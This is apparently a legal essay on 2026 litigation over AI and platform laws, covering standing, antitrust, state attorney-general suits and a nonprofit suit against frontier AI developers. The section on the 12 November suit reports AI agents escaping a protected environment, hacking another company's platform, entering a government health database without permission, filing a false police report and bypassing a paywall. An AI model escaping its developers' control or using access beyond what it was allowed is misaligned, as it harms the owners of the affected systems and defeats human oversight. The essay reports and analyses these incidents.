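In October the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, lifted injunctions against two more laws. NetChoice had not shown that it was likely to win its challenge to Georgia's age-check law, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law*. In the Florida case, the judges remarked that "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected" by the state's restrictions (MediaPost, *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules*, 2026). The remark is relevant to the level of scrutiny, because a law that favoured one political side's platforms would almost certainly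 fail. Both rulings concern only whether the states may enforce their laws while the cases continue.

In late August, a federal appeals court revived NetChoice's attempt to block a Tennessee law that bars anyone under 18 from opening a social media account without a parent's consent (MediaPost, *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says*, 2026).

A broad law is harder to justify than a narrow one because it restricts more speech. But it is also harder to strike down entirely, because since 2024 the Supreme Court has required a challenger to compare all the law's unconstitutional uses with its legitimate ones. Florida's separate law on how platforms moderate posts shows the effect of this requirement. Judge Robert Hinkle blocked the law in 2021, but in June 2026 he denied both sides a ruling without a trial, even though, as Masnick reports, he thought part of it was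 "literally impossible" to obey.

### Two laws that xAI wants to stop

The California law that xAI challenged has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. The law is one response to harms that go unnoticed. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wonders whether xAI's chatbot Grok learned from one of her drawings. The summary may tell her where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but the law does not clearly require a searchable list of works.

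xAI argued that the law forced it to speak and took its trade secrets without payment. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI also had to show that the required information contained trade secrets, and its claim was too abstract. Vagueness usually defeats people with dispersed injuries, such as the environmental groups in *Summers* that could not name a member, but here it defeated the company. California did not have to identify anyone whom secrecy about training data had hurt.

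xAI took the case to the Ninth Circuit, which heard argument on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later. The choice of test may matter more there. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the free speech organisation's amicus brief, which asks for relaxed review of laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. A recent ruling by the same appeals court may offer a clue. In November it allowed California to make companies report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). A summary of a company's own training data looks closer to the first group, since the company already has the facts. xAI can reply that its competitors would learn more from a list of datasets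 than from a figure for carbon dioxide.

Colorado's AI Act covers more activities. It requires developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination by software in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and insurance, so a Colorado lender that used the farm-loan software might have to check how it treated different groups. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts. A farmer denied a loan would therefore depend on the state to enforce the act.

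xAI sued on 9 April 2026, claiming that building an AI model is an "expressive act" and that any law telling it how to do so must pass strict scrutiny (JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*). If judges agreed, the same test could apply to many safety rules about training. The claim is more convincing for a chatbot that discusses politics than for a program that scores loan applications, which expresses very little to anyone. Under strict scrutiny, Colorado might also have to show that the discrimination is a real problem, as California failed to do with video games. That would be harder to prove from complaints, because people whom software ranks low seldom know it, so a legislature in Colorado's position would need to test such software before it voted.

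Colorado has not been a determined defender of its AI Act. Its governor and attorney general had both expressed reservations about the law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The federal Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, which Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* calls the Trump administration's first attempt to limit state AI laws through litigation. On 27 April a magistrate judge paused enforcement before any judge had ruled on xAI's constitutional claims. The law was due to take effect about two months later, and the legislature was still considering whether to replace it.

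### Subscribers against a slowdown

AI companies may also want to restrain themselves together, but a different law limits this. On 18 September 2026 four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They rely mainly on events of 12 September, when Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk publicly supported his proposals.

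The injury each subscriber could claim from a slowdown in development is tiny but easy to put into dollars. If the slowdown cost each of ten million subscribers $1 a month, their combined loss would be $10 million a month, and a class action could claim three times that because antitrust law triples damages. None of those subscribers could sue merely because faster development slightly raised their risk of dying.

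The subscribers still have to prove an agreement. Executives can praise the same idea without promising each other anything, and companies are allowed to ask the government together for a law that limits them all. In his essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver" from antitrust law for safety talks. The subscribers' best evidence may be Altman's reply that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, but he was talking about reassuring the public on safety, which need not involve slowing down.

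Both sides in the case say they are protecting the public. The subscribers say they would not object if each company slowed down on its own or if Congress regulated them all. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that leaving safety to private agreements among profit-making companies could "kill us all".

### Why safety is no defence

If the subscribers prove an agreement to slow down, the companies probably cannot defend it by showing that it made the world safer. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978, available on Justia). The government had sued over the Society's code of ethics, which forbade its 69,000 members to compete on price. An engineer could not quote a fee until the client had chosen him, and had to withdraw if the client insisted. The Society argued that the cheapest bidder would do inferior work and endanger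 the public. The trial judge ruled against it without deciding whether price competition had ever led to dangerous engineering, and the Supreme Court held that he did not need to decide that question.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the Society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Justice Stevens explained that under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, a judge may ask only whether a restraint of trade has an unreasonable effect on competition. The Society's defence hurt its case, because the ban could prevent shoddy work only by keeping fees up. Stevens thought Congress had already decided that competition improves products, including their safety. An exception for dangerous goods would cover cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts, leaving little of the Act. Industries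 that want an exemption must ask Congress, which has given one to farm cooperatives and insurers, among others.

His reasoning is most persuasive when the buyer bears the danger. A city commissioning a bridge can pay more for a careful engineer. But if hackers use a chatbot to attack a city's water supply, they endanger residents who never chose to use it, and the chatbot's customers have little reason to pay for those residents' protection. Competition may then make products more dangerous. In July 2026, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

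The argument for Stevens's rule is that companies that agree on safety also gain from competing less, and without the rule a judge would have to work out which motive was real. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) points to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Justice Blackmun agreed with the result in 1978 but would have left open whether a profession could ever defend a restraint by citing benefits other than competition, because the engineers' ban went much too far either way.

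The ruling leaves room for some cooperation. Stevens noted that courts had upheld sales restrictions that protect the public when they do not reduce competition. An agreement to share safety test results might therefore be lawful, while an agreement to delay new models would be at much greater legal risk. Congress looks unlikely to grant the companies an exemption, since Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would do so. Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption, but several wanted officials to explain what is allowed, for instance through letters saying whether the Justice Department would challenge a plan. Such a letter would reassure a company about the department, but subscribers could still sue.

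## Suits on the public's behalf in state courts

Subscribers who accuse AI companies of agreeing to slow down can each claim to have lost a few dollars, but people who think the companies are moving too fast have mostly lost nothing yet. Several attempts in 2026 to restrain AI developers on the public's behalf therefore began in state courts, where Article III's injury requirement does not apply. The plaintiffs were state officials and nonprofit organisations, and each had to explain why it could sue for people who cannot.

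### Officials who need no injury of their own

American states have long been able to sue for their residents. In 1907 the Supreme Court let Georgia sue two copper companies in Tennessee whose fumes were killing forests in Georgia, although the state owned very little of the land. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that a state has its own interest in the earth and air within its borders, whatever the landowners want.

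Today a state attorney general more often relies on a consumer protection statute. Such a law usually lets the attorney general sue over deceptive or unfair business practices without naming an injured customer, and demand documents before filing suit, which no private plaintiff can do. Before any farmer complained, an attorney general with questions about the farm-loan software could request rejection figures from a private lender that used it. This is the best way American law has to address undetected harm, but it depends on someone in the office thinking to ask.

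The 2026 suits began with harms that had already made the news. In June the Florida Department of Legal Affairs, the attorney general's office, sued OpenAI over what it called misrepresentations about ChatGPT. It alleged that the chatbot had helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and addicted children. It also alleged that users had lost critical thinking skills, an injury that hardly any single user could prove. On 28 September it asked a judge for a temporary injunction against building new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The request is before a state court in Highlands County (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026).

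The judge had not ruled by mid-November. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that after the filing an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. If Florida's suit caused the pause, the state got much of what it wanted without a ruling. But the suit may not have been the cause, because OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' computers that summer and the company had its own reasons to stop.

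On 14 October, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion, and misled customers about its safety, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The accusations also involve hacking, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states want penalties and changes to the product, and some also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values.

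States have a good deal of leverage in such cases. The October suits against OpenAI followed a settlement with Meta over children's safety, which *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts at $18 billion. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, puts it at $16.7 billion and raises the possibility that the new suits will bankrupt OpenAI.

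The demand about self-improving models fits these claims badly. If a company lied about how safe its chatbot is, a judge can make it stop lying, pay penalties and change the chatbot. It is harder to justify banning a research method that the customers never encountered. Florida's request has the same weakness, although its claim that OpenAI released the product carelessly connects the request somewhat better to the alleged wrongdoing.

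Scalia's objection to judges who protect the majority is weaker here, since voters in most states elect their attorney general. But a judge in Highlands County, Florida, who stopped OpenAI's training would affect users everywhere, and only Floridians can vote out their attorney general.

### A danger to a whole community

Nuisance law offers another way to sue over a shared harm. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something that belongs to the public, such as a highway or clean air. Officials can ask a judge to order it stopped. California's civil code lets a private person sue over a public nuisance only if it has injured her in a way that differs from the harm to the general public.

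Ten California cities and counties sued paint makers over lead paint in old houses, much of which had not yet poisoned anyone. In 2017 an appeals court upheld the finding of a nuisance because the companies had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous to children. The court limited the order to houses built before 1951, and the companies later settled for $305 million to pay for dealing with the paint. The case shows that nuisance law can address a risk before it causes an injury, and that a defendant's knowledge of the danger counts heavily against it.

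Other state courts read nuisance law more narrowly. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that nuisance law does not cover making and selling lawful products. The court worried that a broader reading would lead judges to regulate whole industries.

### The suit of 12 November

Four nonprofits have tried to combine nuisance claims with claims under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which lets some private plaintiffs ask a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. On 12 November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI entities in San Francisco Superior Court. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey.

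They begin with what AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, have already done. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, hundreds of agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI in July, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI did not find out until days later. Developers then began investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar events. The nonprofits describe four:

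- An agent tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library.
- An agent got into an Australian government healthcare database without permission.
- An agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police.
- An agent bypassed a paywall to read Georgia's vote count data.

The first two involved OpenAI's models and the others Anthropic's. The July break-in is the best documented. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) identifies the victim as Hugging Face and notes that OpenAI acknowledged the incident, Hugging Face published its findings, and independent researchers looked into it.

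The nonprofits then quote the companies' leaders, including Amodei's 25% estimate and Musk's remark that AI could bring "civilization destruction". In 2015 Sam Altman said, apparently at least half in jest, that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Two days before the suit, Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, gave investors a more sober warning that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Companies list remote dangers in disclosures to investors partly to protect themselves from shareholders' suits, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic expects a catastrophe, but it is strong evidence that the company knows one is possible, and knowledge mattered in the lead paint case.

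Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

1. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.
2. Developing artificial general intelligence, which would match or exceed people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence.
3. Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks.
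4. Deploying systems that hack other people's computers.
5. Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The nonprofits argue that these practices endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property, including computers. They are seeking an injunction but no money. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), one order would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best system on the day of filing. The other would bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research aimed at more capable ones.

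Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond. No defendant had answered in court by 13 November, and no judge had ruled. The companies may well point to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed on 29 September and which calls for them to commission outside safety checks. EconoTimes notes that the accord has no binding timeline and no sanctions.

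### Two hundred hours of staff time

Until 2004, almost anyone could sue on behalf of the general public under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). Some law firms abused this by suing large numbers of small businesses, such as garages and restaurants, over trivial breaches and offering to settle for a few thousand dollars. That November, the state's voters passed Proposition 64. A private plaintiff now has standing only if they suffered an injury in fact and "lost money or property" because of the challenged practice. Public prosecutors are exempt, so a district attorney could bring the same suit without showing either.

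According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the four nonprofits say AI forced them to spend money by diverting resources from other planned work to deal with the harms the companies' models threaten. None says that an AI company took its money. EconoTimes mentions such a diversion only at Irreplaceable Education Fund, but one plaintiff with standing would be enough to keep the case going.

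They rely on *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association, which represents doctors, objected to an insurer's policy of discouraging doctors in its network from referring patients outside it. The association sued over its own losses because the UCL does not let an association rely on its members' losses. It said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, advising doctors and contacting regulators. California's Supreme Court held that this could count as lost money, since the association paid its staff and could have used their time for other work. But the organisation must have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, the practice must threaten that mission, and the spending must be separate from the cost of suing.

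Public Citizen, founded in 1971, should have little trouble meeting the condition about its mission. A group devoted entirely to AI safety would have trouble explaining what the defendants' conduct cost it, since it would have spent its budget on AI anyway. No group can count the cost of preparing a 63-page complaint.

The hardest condition to meet is probably causation. The doctors' association could identify the hours it had spent responding to a single Aetna policy that was already in force. An organisation that shifts staff to "AI risk" is responding to a whole industry, and partly to things that have not happened. It would have a stronger case if it showed, for example, that it had warned libraries or hospitals after the July break-in. That would link its spending to the fourth and fifth practices, but only weakly to superintelligence, and not at all to a company whose agents had not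 hacked anyone. The nonprofits might then have standing against only two of the five developer groups.

The companies can also argue, more ambitiously, that if California's voters meant to adopt the federal standing rule, the state should follow that rule as it now stands. Proposition 64's stated purpose is to stop private lawyers from suing without a client who meets the federal Constitution's injury requirement. A year after *Aetna*, Justice Kavanaugh rejected spending as a basis for standing in the mifepristone case.

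This argument is unlikely to succeed in San Francisco. The California Supreme Court has interpreted the statute, and a trial judge has to follow that interpretation whatever the federal courts do afterwards. *Aetna* is also stricter than the theory Kavanaugh rejected, because it excludes spending on the suit itself. But the defendants can afford to appeal, and the California Supreme Court could narrow its own ruling.

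Even if the theory works, it is odd that a few hundred hours of staff time would let an organisation ask a judge to restrain an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars. The nonprofits fear that millions of people will die, but they could sue only because of what they spent on staff, much as opponents of nuclear power could sue in *Duke Power* because the plants would warm lakes. A defender of *Aetna* would say that Proposition 64 was meant to stop shakedowns, and that a real expense is enough to distinguish an organisation with a cause from a lawyer looking for settlements.

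### Would a judge stop a technology?

With standing settled, the nonprofits would still have to show that the companies broke a law or acted unfairly. The UCL lets a plaintiff borrow almost any other law and treat a breach of it as an unlawful business practice. If the nonprofits borrow nuisance law, they may not have to prove the special injury that a private nuisance suit requires, though the companies will surely object. In one test that California courts use for unfairness, the judge weighs the usefulness of the business practice against the gravity of the harm to its victims. Under this test, the judge would have to compare the benefits of better AI with a catastrophe that may never happen, and could count a harm spread over everyone.

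Judges have usually tried to avoid comparisons of that size. In a 2011 climate case, several states asked a federal court to limit five power companies' emissions as a nuisance. The Supreme Court refused because Congress had given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency. Justice Ginsburg added that federal judges lack "the scientific, economic, and technological resources an agency can utilize". California judges may also decline to issue an injunction under the state's Unfair Competition Law if it would involve them in complex economic policy. In 2001, an appeals court would not review how a health insurer had passed its financial risk on to a group of doctors.

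No agency licenses advanced AI models, which is an important difference between the companies' position and that of the power companies. Hetzscholdt argues that the nonprofits treat an incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it, and that society uses aircraft and medicines without being able to predict them perfectly. But regulators test aircraft and medicines before anyone may sell them and can withdraw approval, so the comparison supports some kind of oversight at least as well as it supports the companies.

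In 2025 California also passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A judge may not use the UCL to forbid a practice that a statute clearly permits. The companies can argue that the legislature considered the danger and chose disclosure. The nonprofits can reply that requiring a company to publish a safety plan does not permit it to hack a library. That reply is good for the fourth and fifth practices but weak for the second, because the legislature knew in 2025 that these companies were trying to build more capable systems and did not stop them.

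Two months before the suit, lawyers quoted in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could go to court to prevent a catastrophe. Hetzscholdt thinks the evidence of safety problems is substantial but the case for this injunction is much harder to make, which seems right.

### Moving the case, and what an order would do

The companies may try to move the suit to federal court, where the requirements for showing injury are stricter. A defendant can usually do this only if the plaintiff could have filed the suit there, and a federal defence, such as a right to free speech, is not enough. Even then, if the nonprofits lack standing in federal court, the judge would normally have to return the case to San Francisco rather than dismiss it. Oil companies spent years trying to move climate suits by cities and states into federal court, and appeals courts sent most of them back.

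If the companies lost in the state courts, they could still ask the U.S. Supreme Court to hear their free speech arguments. The Court held in *ASARCO* that a state court's order can itself injure a defendant, even if the plaintiff could not have sued in federal court.

On the merits, the incidents help the nonprofits show causation, because a developer whose own agent breaks into a computer during a test cannot blame an independent criminal. But the owners of the computers have the clearest claims, and Hugging Face is not a plaintiff.

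Suing five developer groups at once also makes an injunction more useful than suing a single company would, though developers in China and elsewhere could still carry on.

The wording is also ambiguous. Suppose a company finishes a model that is better than its predecessor at reading X-rays but worse at breaking into computers. To decide whether it is "more capable", the judge would have to choose which abilities to count. The ban on autonomous AI research has a similar problem. If an engineer asks a model to run a hundred experiments overnight and pick the best, reasonable people could disagree about who directed the research.

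A narrower order would be easier to write and defend. A judge could, for instance, require the companies to cut off internet access during tests and to tell victims within a day if an agent escapes. Such an order would respond to what has already gone wrong and would protect everyone online. A state court could lawfully issue it even though it would help people outside the suit, because *Trump v. CASA* limits only federal judges, and California's Supreme Court held in 2017 that a private UCL plaintiff may seek an injunction that mainly benefits the public. The order would still leave the companies free to build the systems the nonprofits most fear.

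### Who may enforce a charity's promise

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 to hold it to a promise it had made to the public. He had helped found it as a nonprofit in 2015 and had given it about $38 million. He argued that its leaders had abandoned its mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity in order to enrich themselves.

Humanity cannot sue to enforce that mission. A charity has no owners, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to identify, so the law normally leaves enforcement to the attorney general. California's statute also lets a few others sue, including the charity's directors and officers, people with a contractual or property interest in its assets, and anyone the attorney general permits. The rule protects charities from repeated suits by disappointed supporters and competitors, and Musk was both a donor and the owner of a rival AI company.

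The California attorney general declined to join Musk's suit against OpenAI. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure its business after it accepted conditions, some of them about safety. Musk's claims failed in 2026, and *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026), a June briefing from the law firm Faegre Drinker, lists them as "tossed". His claims rested on his own gifts and what OpenAI's founders had told him about them, so someone who had given nothing would have had no case, even though OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit humanity.

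Requiring the attorney general's permission is an attractive model for suits over dispersed harms because a private group can pay for the suit and do the work while an elected official decides whether it serves the public. It would not satisfy people who think the attorney general is failing to protect the public.

### Everyone the Dutch state might score

Dutch law makes it much easier for organisations to start a suit on the public's behalf. From 2014, a law in the Netherlands let government bodies combine their records on matters such as work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts in a system called System Risk Indication (SyRI). Its software picked out people who might be committing fraud. Officials used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods. They did not tell the people it flagged, and they kept the risk model secret so that nobody could learn to avoid it.

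The Dutch civil code allows a foundation or association to sue to protect the similar interests of other people, if its own statutes commit it to those interests. Several human rights and privacy groups used this rule to challenge the SyRI law, and a large trade union joined them. An American court would have asked which plaintiff the software had scored. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud is important, but because the government would not disclose how the model worked, neither they nor the people it scored could check whether it was fair. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI.

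Like the Strasbourg judges in *Roman Zakharov*, the Dutch judges could review the law without knowing whom the system had selected. Secrecy counted against the government, whereas in *Clapper* it had counted against the plaintiffs. The groups did not need a payroll record or a leaked file as evidence. A Dutch equivalent of the farmer at the bottom of the pile would have benefited from the ruling even if he never learned that the system had affected him.

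Such suits sharpen the worry about a second legislature. The Dutch parliament tightened the rules in 2020, though less for groups that pursue an ideal than for those seeking money. Easy standing also does not settle what a judge may order. The environmental group Milieudefensie used the same route to sue Shell, and in 2021 it won an order requiring the company to cut the emissions linked to its business by 45% by 2030. An appeals court overturned the order in 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce emissions, but found no accepted figure for how much a single company must cut, and doubted that selling less fuel would help if others sold it instead. The AI companies could make both arguments in San Francisco.

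The Dutch groups could also challenge SyRI only because a published law described it. In the same years, the Dutch tax authority used another risk model to select parents for checks on their childcare benefits, and wrongly accused tens of thousands of them of fraud. A few persistent lawyers, journalists and members of parliament exposed this years after the first families had lost their money.
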